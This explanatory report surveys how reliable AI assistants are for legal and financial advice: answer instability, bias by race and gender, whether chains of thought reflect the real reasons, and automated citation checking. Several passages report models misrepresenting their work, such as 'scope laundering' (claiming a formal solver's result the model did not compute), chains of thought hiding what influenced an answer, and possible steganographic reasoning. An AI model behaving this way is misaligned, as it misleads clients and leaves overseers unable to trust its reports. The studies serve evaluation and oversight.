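However, a professional does not have to rely on the client's first account. In the 104 reviews that Zhong and colleagues studied, reviewers made at least 583 requests for evidence, or more than five per review. An adviser can ask to see the letter, the contract or the tax return, which may contain the decisive fact even if the client has never noticed it. Professional rules, such as the CFP Board standards for planners, also limit what an adviser can do without the facts. Similarly, Bystroński, Tagowski and colleagues (2026) note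 in *Factual State Discovery Benchmark* that a tax authority needs a complete description of the taxpayer's situation before it can issue a ruling.

Software can reproduce part of this process. *I Don't Know What to Say* (2026) describes a system that generates a questionnaire from the user's question and links each item to a specific legal provision. In a user study and further tests, the system made users' questions more complete and was easy for non-experts to understand. Such a questionnaire could have prompted the tenant to say when the tenancy began.

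Many people have no professional to interview them. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, about three quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in US state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. Their realistic alternative to an assistant may be no advice at all, and the household study suggests that imperfect financial advice can still leave such people better off. But a wrong answer about an eviction notice can be worse than none, because a tenant who trusts it may move out of a home the landlord could take only by winning in court.

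## Answers that change when the question is repeated or reworded

A model is stable if it reaches the same conclusion when someone asks the same question again. If a tenant asks an assistant twice whether an eviction notice is valid, and it says yes the first time and no the second, one of the answers is wrong. A tenant who asked only once would not have seen the conflict.

A model's answer may change when a tenant sends the same message twice, rewords it, or changes a detail that should make no difference, such as their name or sex. Other details, such as where the landlord lives or the cited law, should change the answer. Researchers sometimes alter the cited law to test a model's explanation.

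### The arithmetic of repeated answers

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measures stability as the share of runs that give the most common answer. If a model favours the landlord in 14 of 20 runs and the tenant in the other 6, its stability is 70%. With only two possible answers, the minimum is 50%.

If a model favours one party with probability p and the runs are independent, two runs contradict each other with probability

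2p(1 − p)

If a model gives one of two opposite answers with probability p and the other the rest of the time, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.8 this is 32%, so nearly a third of users who ask twice get opposite answers. At p = 0.95 it is 9.5%. Rare reversals are easy to miss in testing. If a model gives the less common answer in 1% of runs, 20 test runs have only an 18% chance of including it at least once.

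One remedy is to run the question several times and take a majority vote. With three runs and p = 0.8, the vote goes to the favoured party with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.896

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes a model's usual answer more frequent, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model sides with the same party in 80% of independent runs. Two single runs contradict each other 32% of the time, while two majority votes of three runs each do so 18.6% of the time. Voting raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6% if the party the model usually favours should win, but lowers it from 20% to 10.4% if the other party should.

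### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Software normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. If the network gives token i a score zᵢ, the software picks it with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. With two tokens that score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at T = 1 and more than 99.99% at T = 0.1. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same input should always give the same output.

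A model may answer the same question differently each time because computers round numbers as they add them. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A token's score depends on very many such additions, and their order can vary from one run to the next. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. The model then computes every later token from a different text and may reach the opposite conclusion.

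Blair-Stanek and Van Durme list the order in which numbers are added, hardware differences between servers and changing server loads as possible causes of different answers to a repeated question. They could not confirm any of these causes because the models they tested are proprietary. Whatever the cause, a firm that must reproduce an answer for a regulator cannot rely on asking the question again.

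### Hard legal questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built 500 questions from US federal appeals decisions in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and changed the names to make models less likely to recognise the case. Three models then each answered every question 20 times at temperature 0.

| Model | Questions with contradictory answers | Agreement with the court |
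|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, and it gave conflicting answers to 14. OpenAI had fixed that model's temperature at 1, so some variation was inevitable.

All four models date from 2024, so the percentages do not describe current assistants. The general lesson that a consistent model is not necessarily accurate is more likely to hold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the most stable of the three models in the table, yet it agreed with the court only slightly more often than a coin toss would. Very high agreement is unlikely on cases that divided the judges, but the model's consistency did not bring it any closer to the court's view.

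*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reports a related test of newer models, using five cases from the same dataset and ten split decisions from England and Wales and from Ireland. In each trial, two language models argued opposite sides and a third decided the case. The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so a judge unaffected by the quality of advocacy would have favoured each advocate half the time. The strongest advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of its trials against the weakest, depending on which of 20 model set-ups was judging.

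Part of this effect is legitimate, since a judge should respond to a better argument. A low figure is not necessarily a good sign either. A model that decided at random would score 50%, and Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some hard-to-persuade models could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

### Contract questions and majority votes

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared repeating a request exactly with making small changes to it. Each question asked whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a statement, such as that the recipient may copy confidential information. Four models answered one question about each of 30 contracts 12 times with the request unchanged. They answered the same questions another 12 times while the researchers varied which other statements were visible, how many answers they requested and the order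 in which they requested them.

| Model | Same answer to all 12 identical requests | Same answer to all 12 varied requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Jev | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

A test that only repeats identical requests can therefore overstate how stable a model will be in use, where people usually ask the same question alongside different ones. These rates are not comparable with the 2025 results, because most contract questions are easier than a case that split an appeals court.

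On questions about another 93 contracts, taking the majority answer from three runs cost three times as much as a single run and changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Voting could not correct many of the errors because the models gave the same wrong answer too consistently. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all 12 times on 76 of the 93 questions, and six of those answers were wrong. Jev did so on 84 questions, and 17 of those answers were wrong.

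*Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of how models interpret the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts, argues that judges should hesitate to trust a system that is wrong a fifth of the time, even if rewording never changed its answers.

### The same client on two different days

Some of the instability in financial advice comes from clients, who do not answer consistently when advisers ask how much risk they are willing to take. In a US survey, 3,712 people answered the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009, and 41% chose a different one of the four possible answers the second time.

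Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, tested how this affects a model's recommendations. For each of 800 households from the survey, they gave seven models the household's age, education, income and wealth in 2007, with either its 2007 or its 2009 answer about risk. The models recommended what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks. For the first 200 households, the researchers also sent each prompt twice.

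The table gives the average change in the recommended percentage, in points.

| Model | Same prompt sent twice | 2007 answer replaced by 2009 answer, all households | Only households whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 24.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 27.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | 15.3 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
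| Grok 4.7 | 1.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 34.3 |

The models gave fairly stable advice when the prompt was identical, so most of the variation came from the client's answer. Setting the temperature to 0 made no detectable difference. Three rewordings of the prompt changed the average swing by at most 2.5 points, although this does not show how much a rewording changed the advice for any one household.

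Some clients may have had good reason to change their answers, because the 2008 financial crisis happened between the two interviews. Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 171 people in Basel and Berlin who had rated their willingness to take risks twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. Changing only the rating moved the advice by 11 to 18 points.

Advice ought to respond to a client's attitude to risk, but a single unreliable answer deserves only partial weight. A standard statistical estimate of the true attitude is

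t̂ = m + λ(x − m), with λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here x is the client's answer and m is the answer that their age, wealth and other facts would predict. The correlation between people's two answers, ρ, was 0.47, and the facts explained 21% of the variation in answers (R² = 0.21). This gives λ = 0.33, so a client who moves up one level on the four-level scale should count as having moved up a third of a level. By this standard, the models reacted 2.4 to 3.3 times too strongly.

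That multiple depends on assumptions, including that the correlation measures the answer's reliability. If the true reliability were 0.8, higher than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, six models would still overreact by 30% to 50%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would react by about the right amount. The swings do not depend on this calculation. They were about twice as large for clients under 40 as for those aged 60 and over. Half of the younger clients had changed their answer, compared with 31% of the older ones. The models also moved their advice further when a younger client's answer changed, because they limit how much stock they recommend to older clients, whatever those clients say about risk.

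### One clarifying question

Bakshi and colleagues also tested ways to steady the advice on 200 of the households. Each prompt showed the client's earlier answer and a new one that was one level away. When asked about the change, the client said in one version that they had picked the wrong statement by mistake, and in another that the change was deliberate. A good adviser would ignore the mistake and follow the deliberate change.

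| Approach | Change in advice after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, relative to advising immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Advise immediately | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Warn the model that such answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Ask the client one question first | 1.9 points | 112% |

The warning weakened the response to both kinds of change, because the model could not tell them apart. In the main test, the warning also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk. Asking the client worked much better. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the benefit came from the information rather than the conversation.

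This was a best case because the researchers supplied the question and scripted a clear reply. In practice, models often fail to ask for missing facts, and clients may not know why their answer changed. The study also measured recommendations rather than losses to clients.

### Seven chatbots, and the same client described differently

In the *Journal of Financial Planning* in 2026, Swarn Chatterjee, Brenda Cude and Gianni Nicolini compared the free versions of seven chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity), which they used in a single week of August 2025. The chatbots recommended emergency savings of between $19,500 and $37,500 for a family of four with an income of $100,000, according to Quartz (2026). For a cautious 30-year-old with $300,000 to invest, six recommended holding between 15% and 40% in stocks, and Gemini declined to answer, according to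 White's *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think*.

The chatbots agreed more closely on how much a retiree should withdraw each year. According to the university's own account, *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026), all seven recommended 4% for every profile, but Quartz reports that two recommended 5% for some.

Two chatbots can disagree, as two planners can, without either being unstable. The second part of the study is a more direct test of stability because the researchers changed only the race and gender of the person in the prompt. DeepSeek recommended 75% in bonds for an African American man but 30% for a white man or a white woman. Meta AI recommended the most bonds for the white woman. Peat reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans, while Claude recommended $37,500 every time.

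Chatterjee suggests that a model may assume a man from a minority would take longer to find another job. Even if that is true on average, the client cannot correct an unstated assumption.

None of these three accounts mentions running the same prompt repeatedly, which would show how much of each difference was ordinary variation. A gap of 45 points looks too large to be chance, given that the models Bakshi and colleagues tested varied by about 4 points at most on average, but those models did not include DeepSeek.

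Larger studies support the finding about gender. In the household study by Choukhmane and colleagues, the gender label alone accounted for about a third of the gap between the shares recommended to women and to men, according to MIT Sloan. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) reports that GPT-4o estimated higher income and wealth for Indian men than for women with otherwise identical profiles. Adding the person's caste did not reduce the gap, but adding their district reduced it sharply, which suggests that the model had partly used gender as a substitute for missing information.

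### Instability and professional disagreement

Lawyers and financial advisers also disagree on hard questions. Every case in the 2025 dataset had divided a panel of judges, so a model may favour different sides in different runs because the question really is close. A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the same arguments. In a case about commercial speech, for example, they differed on whether a restriction went further than necessary.

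When judges disagree, the court publishes the dissent, but the user of an assistant normally sees the answer from only one run. Disagreement between two judges is also different from one judge deciding by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme cite the case of James Shull, a Virginia judge who tossed a coin to settle a child custody dispute. The state's supreme court removed him from office, even though the dispute may have been close.

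A model's instability on a question is also weak evidence that the question is close. If instability came mainly from the questions, the three models should have changed their answers on many of the same ones. All three did so on only 24 of the 500, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Every question in this set was hard, so the overlap might be larger in a mixture of easy and hard questions.

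None of these studies had a lawyer or planner decide the same case twice, so they can't show whether professionals are more stable than models. Bakshi and colleagues cite research in which a model's advice varied with clients' stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers' did. They also cite evidence that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles, which is stable but may not suit the clients.

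When an assistant's answers vary, the variation most plausibly reflects real uncertainty if competent professionals disagree and the reasoning in each run is sound. The assistant should then say that the outcome is uncertain and identify the point it depends on. The variation is a defect if the question, such as how many shares a company bought back, has one right answer, or if the conclusion changes with the client's race.

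Answers sometimes differ because the question leaves out an assumption. If one run tells a 60-year-old saver that the money will last until 83 and another that it will run out at 76, the runs may have assumed different investment returns. Stating the return in the question would then resolve the contradiction. A stable answer can also hide uncertainty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer all 20 times on nearly nine in ten of the questions that had split the judges, and a lawyer who saw only those answers could have mistaken an open question for settled law.

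## Whether the reasons a model gives are the reasons for its answer

A model can give the same sound explanation every time and still reach its answer in some other way. For example, an assistant might call a notice to quit invalid because the tenant sounds indignant, but cite section 5 of the Housing Act 1988 as its reason. Reading the explanation more carefully won't reveal this. A reviewer has to change the input, such as the tenant's tone, and see whether the answer changes.

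### How an explanation and an answer come apart

A language model can give reasons for an answer without consulting any record of how it chose that answer. If the answer comes first, the model writes a justification to fit it. Even if a chain of thought comes first, the model may already favour one answer before writing the steps.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs a different test.

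| Failure | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc rationalisation | The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it | Add something that influences the answer, such as a hint, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Scaffolding | The model needs the extra text to compute its answer, but the words don't describe the computation | Remove or alter steps and see whether performance falls as expected |
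| Steganography | The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see | Paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance falls |

Post-hoc rationalisation is probably the most important of these for legal and financial advice, because it can make an answer based on a client's wishes or a stereotype look like the result of analysis.

The explanations a model is trained on can affect whether the reasons it gives are the reasons for its answer. *JPO* (2026) describes a model for predicting criminal judgments that learned from a second model's explanations. The second model was given each case with the court's judgment, and in early experiments it worked backwards from the judgment. The researchers then instructed it to reason forward from the facts. The model trained on the new explanations predicted sentences better, and its predictions changed more reliably when legal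 experts edited a decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs.

### What users see of the reasoning

Most users of the leading commercial models never see the raw chain of thought. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, says that no setting returns it. Current Claude models return no reasoning text by default, but developers can request a summary written by a different model. OpenAI's developer guide for GPT-5.5, *Reasoning models*, says that OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request. Google lets developers switch on "thought summaries" of Gemini's reasoning.

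These guides cover the interfaces that other companies use to build products, so the maker of a legal research tool can decide whether its users see a summary or nothing. The laboratories' own chat products may work differently. People who run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can read everything it writes.

Davies and Bearman give two reasons for withholding the raw text. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers.

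A lawyer checking an assistant's work will therefore usually have only the explanation in the answer, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a minor influence such as the tenant's tone might not count as a key idea. PRBench's transparency criteria reward an answer for showing its steps whether or not the model followed them, so they don't address this problem.

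### A counterfactual test, step by step

A counterfactual test changes one thing that the explanation says was decisive and keeps everything else the same. For the tenant's question it would work like this:

1. Ask whether the notice is valid, and record the verdict and the authority. Here the assistant says the notice is invalid because of section 5.
2. Replace the authority with one that points the other way. The tester could supply an altered section 5, under which a notice to quit does end an assured tenancy, and tell the model to apply that text.
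3. Ask again without changing any of the tenant's facts.
4. Compare the verdicts. If the notice is now valid, the verdict depended on section 5. If it is still invalid, section 5 may not have been the real reason.

The verdict can also stay the same even if the model gave its real reasons. The date in the tenant's letter is too early even under the altered section 5, so the letter would still fail. The tester would need to change the date to 31 December and make sure the letter had no other defects. The model might also detect that the text is wrong and apply the real statute, which is what a tenant would normally want.

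A changed verdict can mislead too, because models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests should account for this variation and not treat a single output as definitive. The tester therefore has to run both versions several times and see how much more often the verdict changes when the authority changes than when it stays the same.

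### Citing an authority without depending on it

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran a version of this test on seven open-weight models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. They told the models to name the authority they relied on, then replaced that authority with an unrelated one, which is a weaker change than reversing the law. In their example, prison staff read a prisoner's medical correspondence without consent. The model must say whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It then gets the same facts with Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should answer yes and then no.

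The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed much less consistently:

| Benchmark | Question | What the researchers replaced | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Did the state violate this article? | The article | 31.0–65.5% |
| SCOTUS | Does this US Supreme Court opinion concern this area of law? | The area of law | 30.0–76.7% |
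| ContractNLI | Does this confidentiality agreement contain this obligation? | The obligation | 43.3–50.0% |
| CaseHOLD | Which of five holdings fits the gap in this court opinion? | The name of the cited case | 0.0–21.7% |

A perfect model would have changed its verdict on 40% of the ContractNLI contracts, not 100%, because the correct answer differed between the two obligations in only 12 of the 30. The models changed their verdicts slightly more often than that, but partly on the wrong contracts. Three of the six models tested each changed 13 verdicts, eight on the 12 contracts where the correct answer differed and five on the 18 where it did not.

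The CaseHOLD result is weak evidence of unfaithfulness. Sadhu and colleagues changed only the case name, to "Doe v. Roe", and a careful lawyer could often choose the same holding from the surrounding text. The researchers acknowledge that the name may have been redundant.

A better measure uses only cases in which the correct answer must change. In those, the models changed 21.4% to 66.7% of their verdicts across the other three benchmarks. Even this measure counts ordinary mistakes as failures to follow the authority. If a model answers each yes-or-no question correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, it changes its verdict when it gets both questions right or both wrong. The probability of that is

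a² + (1 − a)²

Qwen3-8B was 76.7% accurate on the original contract questions. At that accuracy, it would be expected to change 64% of its verdicts. It changed 66.7%, so its ordinary errors are enough to explain why it did not change them all. On the human rights cases it was 88.9% accurate, which gives an expected rate of 80%, but it changed only 48.1% of its verdicts. Its verdicts on those cases seem to have depended less on the article than its accuracy would suggest. The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on the replacement article.

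Some of the changes were probably due to wording. When the researchers reworded the human rights question without changing the article, five of the models changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of their verdicts.

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find when each model settled on a verdict by decoding its internal state at the end of every sentence. On the human rights cases, no verdict settled before the model had named the article. But the models had to name an authority and usually did so in their opening sentence, which left the method little chance of detecting an earlier decision. The result is therefore weak evidence that the article also came before the verdict in the models' reasoning.

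Each test used about 30 cases per model, so many margins of error are wide. The models are also much weaker than the assistants that professionals can buy in late 2026. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, changed its verdict in 76.7% of the Supreme Court cases but 40.0% of the human rights cases, so greater size did not clearly help. The models tested nearly always gave the correct citation whether or not their verdict depended on it, so a correct citation from them is weak evidence that the verdict does.

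### Formal logic and real solvers

Software can tie an answer to its stated reasons by deriving one from the other. A formal solver is a program that takes statements in logical notation and works out whether they can all be true together. If P is the text of a contract and H is a claim about it, then

- P entails H if P ∧ ¬H (P is true and H is false) is impossible
- P contradicts H if P ∧ H (both are true) is impossible
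- otherwise the result is neutral.

Suppose P contains the statements that a notice to quit has no effect on an assured tenancy and that this tenancy is assured. P then entails that the tenant's notice has no effect. If the second statement is missing, the result is neutral, because the solver does not add the missing premise.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, compared three ways of answering such questions about real confidentiality agreements. In plain classification, a model reads the text and gives a verdict. In the other two methods, the model first translates the text into logical formulas. It then either reports the formal result itself, under an instruction to run the solver, or the researchers run a real solver called Z3. These are the percentages of correct answers:

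| Model | Plain classification | Model reports the formal result | Real solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The models often reported that a contract entailed or contradicted a claim when the real solver returned neutral. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding the invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering" and conclude that the models reasoned informally and presented the result as the output of a formal procedure. They infer this from the mismatch, which could also arise if a model tried to work through the formulas and made a mistake. Either way, a user who believed that a solver had confirmed the answer would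 be wrong.

All five models were more accurate when they reported the result themselves than when the real solver produced it. One reason is that the solver returns neutral whenever the translation leaves out a necessary assumption, while a model can supply that assumption without stating it. Some translations also failed to run, and after three repair attempts 28.7% of Llama's were still invalid, compared with none of Claude's. A model could therefore give the right answer with a false account of how it got there, and an accuracy score would not reveal this.

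A real solver guarantees that the conclusion follows from the formulas, but the formulas may not match the contract. Some translations added obligations that were not in the contract. Others exposed a difference between logic and ordinary legal reading. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer might conclude that this rules out any purpose not stated in the agreement, but the strictly logical answer is neutral, because the clause does not say that the agreement states the purpose.

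When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, they moved 71 from entailed to neutral. Their two annotators, who had training in formal reasoning, disagreed on 19% of the labels. The researchers suggest that a solver could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a neutral result. A lawyer could then see what the conclusion depends on and decide whether to accept those assumptions.

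### Explanations from frontier models

Tests on stronger models come mostly from outside law, and they are more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. If an assistant says that a notice is invalid because the landlord lives elsewhere, a reader should be able to predict its answer for a landlord who lives in the building.

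The researchers gave 18 models short profiles of people and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or a person earns more than $50,000. They also included moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

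gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Models' explanations of their own answers were also more useful than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decision that an outside observer lacks.

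But some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 15.1% for the smallest models. In one dilemma, a car will hit four men unless it swerves into four women. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. A reviewer who saw only the first answer would have found a coherent principle and no sign that gender mattered.

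Mayne and colleagues think such failures occur mainly because the models have trouble describing how they weigh the most relevant factors. Hidden bias does not seem to be the usual cause. In the income task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the person's education level changed, but no more common when their sex, race or age did. Legal advice often involves more factors than these short profiles, so models' explanations could be even less reliable there.

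Newer models are not clearly more faithful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that adds a patient's opinion to a health question and uses a second model to judge whether the opinion influenced the answer. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale, which made the influence harder to detect than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. Across the wider set of tests, Astra's chains of thought were also shorter, sometimes empty, and often left out the evidence the second model needed.

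Anthropic's recent system cards also report some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models, according to Davies and Bearman. The laboratories use different tests, and no leading laboratory reports results for all three kinds of unfaithfulness. In 2025, Anthropic wrote in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model card that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of faithful reasoning.

Results from one field may not hold in another. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that cut short or corrupted Claude models' chains of thought. That study found that the strength of the link between the reasoning and the answer varied substantially between tasks. A good result on medical profiles is therefore only weak evidence about answers on eviction notices or pensions.

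### People rationalise too

Human professionals don't always decide for the reasons they give either. The American legal realists of the early twentieth century argued that judges often reach a result by intuition and then find rules to support it. A financial planner who recommends nearly the same portfolio to everyone can still write each client a different justification. One could therefore argue that it is unfair to require an assistant's stated reasons to be its actual ones, because professions review the stated reasons without checking whether they led to the decision. An appeal court reviews the trial judge's reasons, and a compliance officer reviews the documented basis for a recommendation.

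When a reviewer can check the whole argument, the reasons a model gives don't have to be the ones that produced its answer. If the assistant's account of section 5 is correct, if the tenancy is assured, and if the conclusion follows, then the notice is invalid however the model got there. Similarly, a reviewer who traces a company's EBITDA to its filings and recalculates the covenant ratio doesn't need to know how the model found the figure.

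The reply is weaker when the argument leaves more than one answer open. On the US appeals cases that had divided judges, models gave pairs of opposite answers, and a legal expert found no unsound analysis in them. A reviewer checking only the arguments would have accepted both answers. Something other than the soundness of the argument decided between them, and if it was the client's race or tone, the written reasons would not show it. Professions have other safeguards for this. For instance, judges must not hear cases in which they have a financial interest, however well they might write the opinion.

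The reply also depends on somebody reviewing each answer. A supervisor who reads ten good explanations and approves an assistant for a thousand tenants is relying on the stated reasons to determine the other 990 answers. GPT-5.2's response to the swapped genders shows how this reliance can fail. Faithfulness also matters where the law entitles a customer to the real reasons for a decision.

None of these studies gave judges or advisers the same tests, so they don't show whether models rationalise more than people do. Models are much easier to test, though. A judge can't forget a case and decide it again with the claimant's race changed, but a firm can rerun a case on an assistant hundreds of times with changes like this, even without seeing the chain of thought. The firm will find only the influences it thinks to vary, so if it changes just the client's race and gender, it could miss the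 effect of an indignant tone.

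## Checking an answer: automated checks, human review and their cost

Somebody has to decide whether an assistant's answer is good enough before a professional uses it. Software and people can both check the answer, but each check covers only some kinds of failure. This section uses examples from the tenants' eviction notices and the company's loan covenant.

| Question | How to check | Example | What can still be wrong |
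|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up in a database | Find section 5 of the Housing Act 1988 | The section may not support the claim |
| Does the source support the claim? | Read the passage next to the sentence that cites it | Section 5 deprives a notice to quit of effect on a periodic assured tenancy | This tenancy may not be assured |
| Is the number the right one? | Trace it to the filing and confirm the company, period, unit and definition | The $105 million is last year's EBITDA and not the past twelve months' | The formula or the limit may be wrong |
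| Does the conclusion follow? | Recalculate, or go through the argument step by step | 420/120 = 3.5, which is below 3.75 | One of the inputs may be false |
| Is anything missing? | Compare the answer with what a competent professional would cover | A landlord cannot use the sale ground in the first twelve months | The reviewer may not know the exception either |

### Checking citations automatically

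Liu and colleagues tested how well agents can check citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022, so the excerpts were unlikely to contain AI text, and planted errors in half of them. The errors were citations that led to no case or to a case with another name, wrong page numbers, quotations altered by a word or two, and misstatements of what the court had decided. They also added 300 model-written statements of what cases had decided. The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

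A checker's recall is the share of real errors it finds, and its precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. An agent using GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% but a precision of only 40.8%, so most of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a recall of 62.8% and a precision of 76.1% when running Opus 4.8. The GPT-5 agent found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. For many cases, only Westlaw and LexisNexis have the page numbers.

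Gaps in CourtListener, the free database, also led models to flag correct citations as errors. It returned nothing for 132 of the correct citations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often searched for the case elsewhere.

False alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings in ordinary work than in the dataset, where about a quarter of the citations were wrong. If only 5% were wrong and Claude Code raised false alarms at the same rate, roughly a third of its warnings would be correct. The excerpts were short, with a median of two citations, but the GPT-5 agent still ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of them. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations. The agents did find over ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs.

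### Auditing an answer claim by claim

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether each claim in a legal answer has support. A model called the Drafter receives a question and eight passages from a search. It writes a conclusion, the rule, an explanation, an application to the facts and the conclusion again, with a citation after each claim. A separate run of the same model, called the Critic, receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the Drafter's reasoning. It splits the explanation and application into individual claims and labels each one supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited.

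In one example, the question is whether a marketing agreement covers ownership of intellectual property. The draft answer is that it does not, and the citation is to clause 9. The Critic labels this answer unsupported because clause 9 concerns revenue sharing. The answer may still be correct, but no single clause can show that a whole contract omits a subject.

The researchers tested GANDR on 185 questions. An answer counted as correct only if it reached the right conclusion and every citation led to a passage the search had returned. GANDR scored 70.8%, and the best alternative, a single prompt with the same answer format, scored 59.5%. A plain prompt scored 38.4%, although it reached the right conclusion 57.3% of the time.

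The audit did not cause the higher score. In 98.6% of runs, the software accepted the first draft because its format was correct, regardless of the Critic's results. When the researchers instead had drafts rewritten until at least 95% of the claims passed the audit, the score fell to 48.1%. An unreliable checker can therefore make answers worse if it can force changes.

The audit helps by showing a reader which claims to question. Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing the Critic's labels. On the 131 claims where they agreed with each other, 80% of the audit's warnings were correct, and the audit caught 87.5% of the claims that the annotators questioned. Those rates imply that the annotators questioned 11 of the 35 claims that the audit had passed.

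The recall figure probably overstates the share of weak claims the audit would catch in ordinary use. Qian and colleagues sampled equal numbers of claims with each label, so three quarters of the sampled claims had warnings. If the audit passed 80% of claims in ordinary use and was equally accurate on each group, it would catch only about 39% of the weak ones. A reader can sensibly start with the flagged claims but still has to read the others. The annotators also worked from the system's list of claims, so the test could not detect any claim that the system had dropped when it split up the draft.

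### Tracing a number to what it measures

A figure can match a filing exactly and still be the wrong answer. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing as the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

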